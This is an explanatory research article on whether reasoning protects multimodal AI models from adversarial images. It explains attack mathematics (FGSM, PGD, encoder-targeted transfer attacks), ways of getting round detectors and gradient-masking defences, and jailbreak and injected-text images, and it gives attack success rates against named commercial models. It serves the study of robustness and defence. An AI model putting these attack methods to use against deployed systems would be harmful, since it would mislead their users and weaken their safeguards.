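# Whether Reasoning Protects Multimodal AI Models from Adversarial Images

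## Adversarial images and how a multimodal model reads them

An adversarial image is a picture deliberately altered, usually too slightly to mislead a person, so that an AI model misreads it. Researchers have known since 2013 that neural networks have this weakness, and the multimodal models that now describe photographs, operate computers and steer robots have it too. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) slightly changed the pixel values of a panda photograph and gave the result to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude through their ordinary web pages. The picture still looks like a panda to a person, but all three models described a dog. In the same demonstrations, a picture of a pizza was described as elephants, and a picture of a dog as leatherworking tools laid out on grass.

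Many multimodal models now reason at length in writing before they answer or act. If an adversarial image makes a model mistake another animal for a dog, this reasoning might expose the error, since a careful description of a dog's ears and muzzle would not fit the animal in the photograph. The model might also just describe the wrong animal in more detail. Judging which is more likely requires knowing how an attacker makes such an image and where in the model the mistake happens.

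### The budget and the attacker

A digital colour image stores three numbers for every pixel (red, green and blue), each between 0 and 255. The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the most an attacker may change any of these numbers, expressed as a fraction of the full range. Under a budget of 8/255, each value may go up or down by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used 16/255. If δ is the change to the image, the rule is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖∞ is the size of the largest change to any single value. The rule doesn't limit how many values change, and most attacks change nearly all of them.

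The budget is a rough stand-in for whether a person would notice the change. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used it this way in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* and called for better measures of what looks alike to people. Budgets also differ a good deal between studies, so comparing success rates from two studies is of little use unless their budgets match. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) tried budgets from 0.05 to 0.20, or roughly 13/255 to 51/255, and a person may well notice changes at the top of that range.

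In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance. Zini and colleagues, for example, made a small open model describe a military tank as an ambulance. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, which is far easier to achieve. With a budget of 0.05, the Thales team's untargeted attacks succeeded at least 93% of the time on each of four open models, while their targeted attacks succeeded between 2% and 41% of the time, depending on the model.

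The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the attacker's result, and researchers define that result separately for each study. Zini and colleagues asked a separate language model whether two one-sentence descriptions had the same content. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy counted an attack as successful when descriptions of the altered image and the target scored at least 0.3 on an automated similarity scale from 0 to 1. That threshold looks low, but human checkers agreed with 93.7% of the verdicts in a sample of 300.

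The attacker's knowledge of the model matters as much as the goal. A white-box attack uses full access to the model's weights and to its gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a small change in each pixel value. Anyone can mount one against a model whose weights are free to download. The weights of commercial models are secret, so attackers use transfer attacks, in which they compute the image on models they can inspect and then use it on the commercial model. This works because different networks tend to make the same mistakes, which the US standards agency NIST (2025) attributes to partly shared boundaries between classes.

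Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy optimised each picture for 300 steps on eight open image-reading networks, which took about six minutes. In one version of the attack, they never queried the commercial model they were targeting. In another, they first sent it 121 queries, most of them about copies of the picture with regions covered up, to learn which regions its answers depended on.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. Many defences have looked strong until somebody tried an adaptive attack, so reasoning should be tested this way too if anyone proposes it as a defence.

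### Why small changes add up

It seems odd that a change of 3% per value could turn one animal into another. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an explanation that needs only addition. Take the simplest classifier there is, a linear score, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

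Suppose a positive score means "panda" and a negative one "gibbon". An attacker who wants a lower score subtracts ε from every input with a positive weight and adds ε to every input with a negative weight. Each input multiplied by its weight then gives a slightly lower value, and these small drops add up to lower the score by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs.

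An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels has n = 150,528 inputs. With an average weight size of 0.001 and a budget of 8/255, the score can move by 0.0314 × 0.001 × 150,528, or about 4.7, although each input contributes only about 0.00003 on average. If the classifier converts scores into probabilities with a logistic curve, a drop from +2.35 to −2.35 changes its output from 91% confidence in a panda to 91% confidence in a gibbon.

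Random noise of the same size barely changes this score, because the harm depends far more on how the changes are arranged than on their size. If each input changes by +8/255 or −8/255 with equal probability, most of the effects cancel. With weights of equal size, the typical shift is ε × m × √n, or about 0.012, which is nearly 400 times smaller than the shift the attacker gets.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of attacked ones. The attack budget was large, at a quarter of the pixel range, but the digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them easily. The team then attacked a deep network, GoogLeNet, with a budget of only 0.007. Its answer for one photograph changed from "panda" with 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" with 99.3%.

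The sum above shows how many tiny changes can add up to a large one, but it does not fully explain why small changes to a picture so easily alter a trained network's output, because deep networks are not linear. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* assumes that a network behaves almost linearly near a given picture. Measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradict this. The original picture and the attacked one fell in different linear pieces of the network, and moving in the attack's direction crossed into new pieces more often than moving in a random direction.

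The recipe that came out of the linear picture works anyway. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, computes the adversarial image x′ in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label and θ the model's weights. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from y. The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry for each pixel value, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. The sign function reduces each entry to plus or minus one, so every pixel value moves by exactly ε in the direction that increases the loss. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired wrong label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

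Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step on a smaller scale:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here, t is the step number and α is the step size, normally well below ε. The projection Π moves any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. Because the attacker computes a fresh gradient at every step, PGD can follow the curvature of the loss, which FGSM ignores. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) attributes PGD's much greater effectiveness to its repeated steps and random starting points.

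Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and got nearly the same final loss every time. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients will do much better. They also trained networks on the images PGD finds. This method, called adversarial training, remains the best-known defence.

### From pixels to an answer

The image classifiers of 2014 output only a label, whereas a vision-language model takes an image and text and answers in text. Zini and colleagues describe the usual process. First, a network called the vision encoder turns the image's pixels into vectors. Most encoders today are vision transformers, which cut the image into small square patches and produce a vector for each. A 224 by 224 pixel image divided into patches of 14 by 14 pixels gives 256 patches. A projection module then maps the vectors into the space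 that the language model uses for words. The language model receives them together with the user's question and generates text one token, or word fragment, at a time. Vision-language-action models, which control robots, output movements instead.

Zini and colleagues needed only the encoder to attack four multimodal models, though it holds just 1.6% to 18% of their parameters. Their attack uses no label. Over 50 small gradient steps, it reduces the mean squared difference between the encoder's output for the altered tank image, v(x′), and its output for a picture of an ambulance, v(x_target). The language model plays no part in this computation, and it receives vectors that resemble those of an ambulance before it generates its first word.

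Reasoning begins after the encoder has turned the image into vectors. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) represents a model that answers directly as a = M(I, p, q), where M is the model, I the image, p the instruction, q the question and a the answer. A model that reasons computes r, a = M(I, p, q), where r is the chain of thought, the text it writes before the answer, and p now asks for that text. The image term is the same in both. The model can draw on the encoder's vectors at every token of r because they stay in its context, but the vectors don't change as it writes.

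Inference-time compute is the computation a model uses on a single query. A reasoning model uses more of it mostly by producing a longer r. In *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness* (January 2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues increased this compute in OpenAI's o1 models by letting them reason for longer, with no adversarial training for the tasks in the study. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (2025), McDonald, Lei and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory forced an open reasoning model to use a set number of tokens on each image.

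One picture showed a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, with an adversarial perturbation added. The model mentioned the snout four times in its reasoning, wrote that it was absent, and gave a wrong answer. The researchers then retrained the encoder to resist perturbations. On the same picture, the new version noted the snout 28 times in 2,048 tokens. The model considered the right feature in both cases, but its conclusion about that feature depended on the encoder. This is a single picture, which the researchers chose as an illustration, but it suggests that the encoder is worth investigating.

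Training a model to reason, by contrast, can change the encoder's weights if the developers allow it. The evidence is mixed on whether it changes them in a useful way. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) follows models through reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind most reasoning models, on four small games and navigation tasks. At 11 points during training, the researchers used probes, small classifiers that predict facts about the scene from a network's internal vectors. The probes did no better on the encoder at the end of training than at the start, but they improved steadily on the language model's layers.

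*RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) reports the opposite for a different kind of training, in which the later stages changed the encoder's representations and reinforcement learning produced stronger ones than training on example answers did. Both results may be right, because they come from different training methods. But stronger representations of ordinary images are not necessarily harder to attack. McDonald and colleagues point out that gains on clean images often fail to carry over to attacked ones.

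In most designs, longer reasoning doesn't change the encoder's output, and reasoning training often doesn't either. Some models are exceptions because they reason with images as well as words. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) distinguishes reasoning about an image in pure text from visual chain of thought, which uses boxes and cropped images. Visual chain of thought can send a crop or an enlargement back through the encoder to produce new vectors.

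Other models imitate zooming and highlighting inside their hidden states, without outputting these steps. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a case in which a nearly invisible perturbation misled such a model and the internal zoom did not recover the evidence. Some models have no separate encoder. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) cites several, including Chameleon, an "early-fusion" model that handles image and text in one network from the start. In these models, perceiving is harder to separate from reasoning.

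### Perturbations, written text, jailbreaks and noise

The term "adversarial image" covers several problems that need different remedies. The one discussed here is misperception, in which a perturbation changes the encoder's output and the model makes mistakes because it has misread the image.

Readable text in an image is a different problem. McDonald and colleagues used a photograph of baseball players with an insult and a refusal to answer written across it, hoping the model would repeat the words as its own. A model that does so has read the image correctly but treated words in the data as if they came from the user. More reasoning about who wrote those words could plausibly help. The categories mix in practice, since the same team also added a perturbation of up to 16/255 to the photograph to make the model more likely to comply.

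An attacker can also optimise an image to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. The mathematics is the same as above, except that the loss rewards the forbidden reply. Zini and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single such image made a model comply with a wide range of harmful requests. The failure in these attacks is that the model breaks its rules, and it hardly matters what the model takes the picture to show. Finding out whether reasoning helps a model keep to its rules therefore would not settle whether reasoning helps it recognise what is in an image.

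The arithmetic of the linear score shows why ordinary noise, blur and compression, which are not designed to mislead a model, do much less harm than adversarial changes of the same size. They can even weaken an attack. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy blurred 50 of their adversarial images by averaging neighbouring pixels, the attack's success rate against GPT-5 fell from 94% to 56%, while JPEG compression barely changed it. A model that handles grainy photographs well may therefore still fail on adversarial ones. The same is true of a model that handles difficult but unaltered photographs, which Zaremba and colleagues tested alongside perturbed images.

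Most of the settings in *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness* are text: arithmetic problems with planted instructions, requests for harmful advice, and web pages that try to hijack an agent. The paper's best-known finding, that attack success often tends towards zero as the model reasons more, comes from these settings. It could hold for planted instructions without holding for altered images, such as a photo of a panda changed so that a model misidentifies the animal.

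### The question

The encoder's output on the attacked image is h′ = v(x + δ). If h′ and the user's question stay fixed while the model reasons for k tokens, does the probability of a correct answer or action rise as k grows?

Higher accuracy on attacked images would not by itself show that reasoning repairs the misreading, since reasoning also raises clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered images. McDonald and colleagues found that a chain of thought raised the accuracy of LLaVA-v1.5, an open model with no adversarial training, from 69.5% to 82% on 200 clean images. Any gain on attacked images needs to be compared with the gain in clean accuracy.

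Attack success can fall without an equal rise in correct answers. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy pushed a picture of a waterbird towards a picture of scissors, the models' descriptions drifted to metallic or scissor-like features. Further reasoning might lead a model to reject scissors but still not recognise the bird. A targeted attack would then count as a failure, even though the user still gets a wrong answer.

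Holding h′ fixed is also a simplification, because a real attacker can change it. Zaremba et al. and McDonald et al. both tested longer reasoning on Attack-Bard, a set of 200 images that other researchers optimised in 2023 to fool Google's Bard chatbot. Those images predate the reasoning models tested on them. An attacker who knows that the target will reason for 2,000 tokens can look for a new δ that still fools the model after that reasoning.

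## What ten years of attacks and defences on image classifiers showed

Most of what researchers know about adversarial images comes from image classifiers. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues used a numerical optimiser to search for small changes to an image that would make a classifier mislabel it. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, people could not see the changes. According to a later summary by Goodfellow, Szegedy and others, the 2013 team also found that very simple classifiers had the same weakness, and that the same altered image often fooled networks with a different design or different training images. *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that this transfer happened even between networks whose training sets did not overlap.

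An adversarial image that fools one network often causes the same mistake in a second network trained on other pictures. This transfer would be rare if adversarial images exploited accidents in one network's weights, so the cause more likely lies in the data or in how people train networks.

Szegedy's team had already tried adding attacked pictures to the training set, but their optimiser was too slow for this to be practical. The one-step FGSM attack was fast enough. On handwritten digits, with each pixel allowed to change by up to a quarter of its range, training on FGSM images cut one network's error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same size hardly helped, leaving the error between 86% and 91%.

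Goodfellow and colleagues had measured the improvement with the same one-step attack, which made it look broader than it was. Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained on FGSM images with a large budget learn to handle those images but have no resistance to PGD, the many-step version.

### Defences that fell to adaptive attacks

By 2017 researchers had proposed many ways to make networks classify attacked images correctly, and most did not work. Several teams instead tried to detect attacked images so that the system could reject them, which seemed easier. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers and evaded them all.

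Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their inventors believed, even when the attacker didn't know a detector was there. Against an attacker who knew everything about the detector, five of the ten added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data such as handwritten digits.

One of these detectors gave a digit classifier an eleventh label, "adversarial", and trained it on attacked digits. It caught 98.5% of new attacks computed on the original, unprotected network. Carlini and Wagner then ran their attack on the protected network itself, treating "adversarial" as another label to avoid. The attack succeeded every time, and the changes to the image were only about 10% larger on average. Another team's detector was a separate network, so Carlini and Wagner combined its scores with the classifier's in a single function and ran gradient descent on it, again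 with 100% success.

A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were claimed to be robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, which are useless to an attacker even though the adversarial images still exist. The team broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, within the limits on the attack that the defenders had chosen.

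A gradient can become useless in several ways, and the team found a way round each:

- Some defences clean the image with a filter that has no usable derivative. Since the cleaned image g(x) looks much like x, the attacker runs the filter normally when computing the network's output, but pretends it does nothing when computing the gradient. The result is slightly wrong at each step and good enough over many steps. The paper calls this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA.
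- Other defences transform the image at random, so a gradient from one run says little about the next. The attacker averages gradients over many random runs.
- In a third group, a network's output goes back in as input many times over, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes along the way. The attacker rewrites the problem in different variables, so as to search only among images that the loop leaves unchanged.

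After these attacks, four of the seven defences had 0% accuracy, and two others had 5% and 9%. The partly broken one, which protected a digit classifier, had 55%. These figures leave out adversarial training, which was proposed as an addition to three of the seven. Of the two defences that didn't obfuscate gradients, one had 15% accuracy. The other, the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, had 47% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes.

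Breaking a defence is easier than establishing one, since an attacker needs only one method that works and a defender has to rule out all of them. Standard tests have reduced this imbalance. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores every entry with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The *RobustBench* paper reports that AutoAttack lowered almost all the robustness figures that defenders had published. The maintainers still invite adaptive attacks, and as of April 2026 the leaderboard included entries whose scores these had lowered further. MeanSparse, a 2024 entry, had 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, enough for first place, but an attack using BPDA cut that to 73.10%, which put it second. Another entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when attacked with images computed on the network it was built from.

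### Training against the worst case

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem with an attack inside it:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attack, which finds the change δ within the budget that makes the loss as large as possible. The outer part is the training, which finds the weights θ that make this worst-case loss, averaged (E) over the training pictures, as small as possible. In practice, the trainer attacks each picture in a batch with a few steps of PGD, adjusts the weights to classify the attacked versions correctly, and repeats this with fresh attacks on the next batch.

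If training could push the inner maximum close to zero for every picture, no attack within the budget would work, including attacks nobody has invented yet. But PGD only approximates the maximum, so adversarial training doesn't prove that a network is robust. The method is supported by evidence that stronger attacks have hardly changed its score. Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures at a budget of 8/255. Athalye and colleagues got 47% a year later at nearly the same budget, and RobustBench now lists 44.04%.

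Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% with ordinary training to 87.3% in the same type of network. It also requires a larger network, because the network must correctly classify every image in a region around each picture. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, some learned nothing and gave the same answer to every picture. Adversarial training also takes more compute, because every training step includes an attack. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that with the usual ten attack steps, each training step takes about nine times as much compute.

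### A guarantee and its price

Other researchers looked for defences that they could prove no future attack would break. Randomized smoothing was the first to work on full-size photographs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, built a smoothed classifier g from any classifier f. To label a picture, g adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of it, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer.

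Suppose f gives label A on at least a share p_A of noisy copies, and any other label on at most a share p_B. Then g returns A for every picture within distance R of the original, where

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. If p_A rises to 0.99 and p_B falls to 0.01, the radius grows to about 1.16.

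Altering the picture by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Of all the classifiers that answer A on a share p_A of the original cloud, the one whose share falls most after this shift has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. With two classes, even that classifier answers A on more than half of the shifted cloud if δ is shorter than σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). The proof does not depend on how f works, so it holds for a network of any size.

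The guarantee is only that the answer stays the same, so a picture that g misreads to begin with stays misread. The shares p_A and p_B are estimated by sampling, so each certificate holds with high probability, not with certainty. Distance here means the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of all squared changes, so slight changes to every pixel value can add up to a large distance. On a 224 by 224 colour picture, changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 12. The table gives the ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues. The last column, added here, shows the max-norm budget that fits entirely inside each radius.

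| Certified L2 radius | Pictures correct and certified | Clean accuracy | Equivalent budget per pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.3/255 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.7/255 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 1.3/255 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 2.0/255 |

At the largest radius, the smoothed classifier gets fewer than half of ordinary pictures right, and its predictions are guaranteed for 12% of them against changes of about two brightness steps per value. Other methods can directly guarantee predictions against a set limit on the change to each pixel, but only for small networks. RobustBench lists one such network with a provable accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255 and a clean accuracy of 44.73%.

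Smoothing is an early example of using more computation per query to gain robustness. The extra computation goes into processing new noisy copies of the image, each from scratch. This is quite different from processing the image once and then writing a longer chain of thought about the result.

### Patterns that people do not use

None of this explains why networks trained on different pictures make the same mistakes. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the mistakes come from real patterns in the data that predict the right label in ordinary photographs but that people don't notice. The paper calls these patterns non-robust features because small changes to an image can reverse them.

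In their main experiment, the team gave each CIFAR-10 training picture a wrong label, such as "cat" for a dog, and altered the picture slightly until an ordinary network classified it under that label. To a person, the resulting training set looks like normal pictures with wrong labels. The team trained a new network from scratch on this set alone and tested it on normal, correctly labelled pictures.

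The new network got 63.3% of them right when the wrong labels had been chosen at random. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original data gives 95.3%. On a restricted version of ImageNet, the figure was 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for ordinary training.

A second version of the experiment gave stronger evidence. The wrong labels followed a fixed rule, so every dog might be labelled a cat and every cat a truck. A network that learned from what people can see would call every dog in the test a cat and score below chance. The actual network scored 43.7%. The only useful information about cats in its training data was in the tiny perturbations, so they must contain something that real cat pictures also contain.

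This also explains transfer, because two networks trained on similar photographs will pick up many of the same hidden patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled pictures. The designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by adversarial images made for the original network.

That explanation is incomplete, because some of the weakness consists of accidents in one network. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial images that do not transfer to other networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. Researchers still disagree about what causes the rest of the weakness. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes superposition, in which a network packs more features into its internal vectors than those vectors have dimensions.

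Ilyas and colleagues argue that when a network classifies an adversarial image of a panda as a dog, it has detected patterns that do indicate dogs in ordinary photographs. If they are even partly right, adversarial images are harder for a reasoning model to resist than they first appear, because a chain of thought works with features that have names, such as ears, fur and muzzles. They also argue that as long as a network relies on patterns people can't perceive, no explanation of its decisions can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. Their argument was about classifiers, but a written chain of thought is also an explanation in human terms, and it could list sensible features that had little to do with how the model classified the image.

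### What scale bought

Adversarial training has improved steadily since 2017, mostly through larger networks and more training images, many of them synthetic. The next table shows the best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench from selected years, at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Year of publication | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| 2017 (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
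| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The best network on RobustBench's leaderboard for 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten categories still gets more than a quarter of them wrong under attack. As of April 2026, that leaderboard had no entry from 2025 or 2026. With a hundred categories, the best accuracy under attack on RobustBench is 42.66%.

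Bartoldson and colleagues, who hold the CIFAR-10 record, also tried to work out how far scale could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality and fitted a formula of the kind developers use for language models:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training pictures and E the loss that remains however large both become. The fitted curve flattens near 90% robust accuracy. In the team's small study, people also scored around 90% on the attacked pictures, because roughly one in ten no longer looks like its original label. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. The record network took a little over 10²¹, so the estimate extrapolates across nearly nine orders of magnitude and could be far off. But scaling the present method would look practical only if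 the estimate were too high by an enormous factor, and Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress needs better algorithms and architectures.

Results on ImageNet are more encouraging. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion pictures from the web. The largest earlier effort used about 200 million parameters. To reduce computation, they used one-step attacks on pictures shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels for most of the training, then three-step attacks on full-size pictures for a short final period. The network reached 71.0% robust accuracy, 11.4 percentage points above the previous record. Its clean accuracy was 83.9%, which Zaremba and colleagues quote in their study of inference-time compute.

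The attack budget was 4/255, half of what CIFAR-10 researchers use, so the 71% is not directly comparable to the 74% on CIFAR-10. Still, 71% accuracy under AutoAttack for a 1,000-category classifier is much higher than the 0% of an undefended network.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) suggest why the remaining gap is so hard to close. They studied the set of all possible pictures that a network labels "cat" with more than 90% confidence. They sampled it by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network was confident, then estimated in how many independent directions the samples vary. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while real photographs of one category vary in only about 10 to 20. If the "cat" region nearly fills the space of pictures,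 a picture of anything else must lie very close to it.

The high dimension may partly restate the weakness it is supposed to explain. If a tiny change is enough to make a network confidently classify noise as a cat, the samples will still be mostly noise, and noise varies in nearly every direction. The comparison between networks is more informative. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks and found that robust accuracy was higher where the dimension was lower, but that even the most robust networks had dimensions far above that of natural photographs.

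They found the same problem in CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, whose image encoder many vision-language models use. Starting from noise, they made pictures that matched a caption such as "a photo of a bedroom" with a similarity score of at least 0.6, while ordinary photographs typically score about 0.3 against simple captions. The set of such pictures had over 135,000 of the 150,528 possible dimensions. When they replaced the caption with gibberish, the set had about as many dimensions.

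### What carries over to models that reason

The work on obfuscated gradients matters for testing reasoning models because these models present the same three obstacles that Athalye and colleagues found ways around in 2018. A reasoning model picks each token from a fixed vocabulary, a step with no usable derivative. It usually picks at random according to the probabilities it has computed, and it feeds each token back in, often thousands of times. An attack that follows the gradient through the whole chain of thought may therefore fail for reasons unrelated to whether the model has recognised the picture.

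Athalye and colleagues list several signs of such a failure, including that transfer attacks work better than white-box attacks despite using less information, that a larger perturbation budget doesn't raise the success rate, or that an unlimited one doesn't bring it to 100%. An attacker can also avoid the problem by ignoring the reasoning and optimising against the encoder alone, as Zini and colleagues did. If a model's reasoning sometimes flags a picture as suspicious, it is working as a detector, so a fair test would include images optimised to avoid being flagged.

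Any model built on adversarial training inherits its limits. Mądry and colleagues trained their digit network at a budget of 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond that. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on max-norm attacks gives limited protection under other distance measures. Scale seems to reduce this problem somewhat. Wang and colleagues trained only against max-norm attacks, yet their network also beat the previous best of its kind by about 14 points on L2 attacks and 13 on L1 attacks, which limit the sum of all changes. Max-norm, L2 and L1 attacks all make small changes to pixel values, so success against them is little evidence of protection against a sticker or a painted sign.

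A classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures does not show how well it resists attack. The undefended network on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 94.78%, slightly above the record holder's 93.68%, but gets every attacked picture wrong. Another entry, published as a defence in 2020, has 93.79% clean accuracy and 0.26% robust accuracy. A reasoning model that scores higher than its predecessors on ordinary images may therefore be just as easy to attack.

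## How often adversarial images still fool commercial models

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, slightly altered 1,000 photographs so that an AI model would mistake each one for a different picture they had chosen. They computed every altered image on open models and changed each pixel value by at most 16/255, or about 6% of its range. In August 2026 they gave the altered images to five recent commercial models and asked for a short description of each image. The attack worked 61.4% of the time on GPT-5.6-Sol, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

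### Why images made on open models work on closed ones

These are transfer attacks on the vision encoder. The attacker changes a photograph until several open encoders produce nearly the same vectors for it as for a target picture. Networks trained on similar pictures often rely on the same patterns. If the commercial encoder shares those patterns with the open ones, its vectors for the photograph also move towards its vectors for the target.

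Attackers use several encoders because a change that fools only one probably exploits a quirk of that network. Jia and colleagues used five: three versions of CLIP, which learned from images with captions; DINOv2, which learned from images without captions; and InternVL3-1B, a small open multimodal model. In *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) left out each kind of network in turn. Success fell most without CLIP, which they attributed to its close resemblance to the encoders in multimodal models.

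A closer match on the open encoders doesn't always make a better attack. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, compared attacks that match the whole photograph to the whole target with attacks that match parts of the photograph. Matching whole images gave the closest match on the open encoders but the lowest success rate on commercial models, probably because the perturbation overfits to the encoders it was computed on and works poorly on others.

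The same team looked at what commercial models wrote when older attacks failed. Depending on the attack, the descriptions were vague, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract", in 6% to 21% of failures on GPT-4o and 45% to 76% on Gemini 2.0. So a model can detect that something is wrong with a picture without identifying the problem. The stronger attacks put recognisable details of the target into the perturbation, which probably makes the picture look less odd.

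These attacks don't take much computing. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, timed eight attacks on a single data-centre GPU. Their own took 109 seconds per image, and the slowest took about four minutes.

### From Bard to GPT-4.5

Commercial chatbots began to accept images in 2023, and researchers attacked them almost at once. In *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023) used open vision encoders and open multimodal models to compute adversarial images, then uploaded the images to Bard. Later teams used these images, known as Attack-Bard, to test longer reasoning.

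The version of the attack aimed at vision encoders made Bard describe 22% of the pictures wrongly, and Bard refused to answer on another 5%. The version aimed at the text that open multimodal models write made Bard describe only 10% wrongly. Bard made no such mistakes on the unaltered pictures, so the perturbations caused the errors. Dong and colleagues also reported success rates of 26% on Bing Chat, 45% on GPT-4 and 86% on Baidu's ERNIE Bot.

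These attacks were fairly weak by later standards. Nearly four in five of the images failed to fool Bard, even though any wrong description counted as a success. When Li, Zhao and colleagues used the same technique to make models report a chosen target, it worked on 9% of images with GPT-4o, 5% with Claude 3.5 and 4% with Gemini 2.0. A model that now describes the Attack-Bard images correctly has therefore passed a rather easy test.

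Li, Zhao and colleagues' own method, M-Attack, succeeded far more often in March 2025. On 100 pictures, it fooled GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 95% of the time, the reasoning model o1 94%, Gemini 2.0 78% and Claude 3.7 37%. Reasoning versions of Claude and Gemini were fooled about as often as the ordinary ones.

The 95% counts any similarity score above 0.3 as a success, but on the scale that later studies give their AI judge, a score of 0.3 to 0.5 means only that two descriptions share a general theme. When later teams reran M-Attack on GPT-4o with 1,000 pictures and a threshold of 0.5, Li, Xu and colleagues got a success rate of 57.6% and Wang, Ma and colleagues got 68.1%. Li, Zhao and colleagues used a stricter measure of their own, which checked descriptions for keywords that people had assigned to each target. GPT-4o's descriptions contained at least half the keywords for 54% of the pictures, and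 all of them for 13%.

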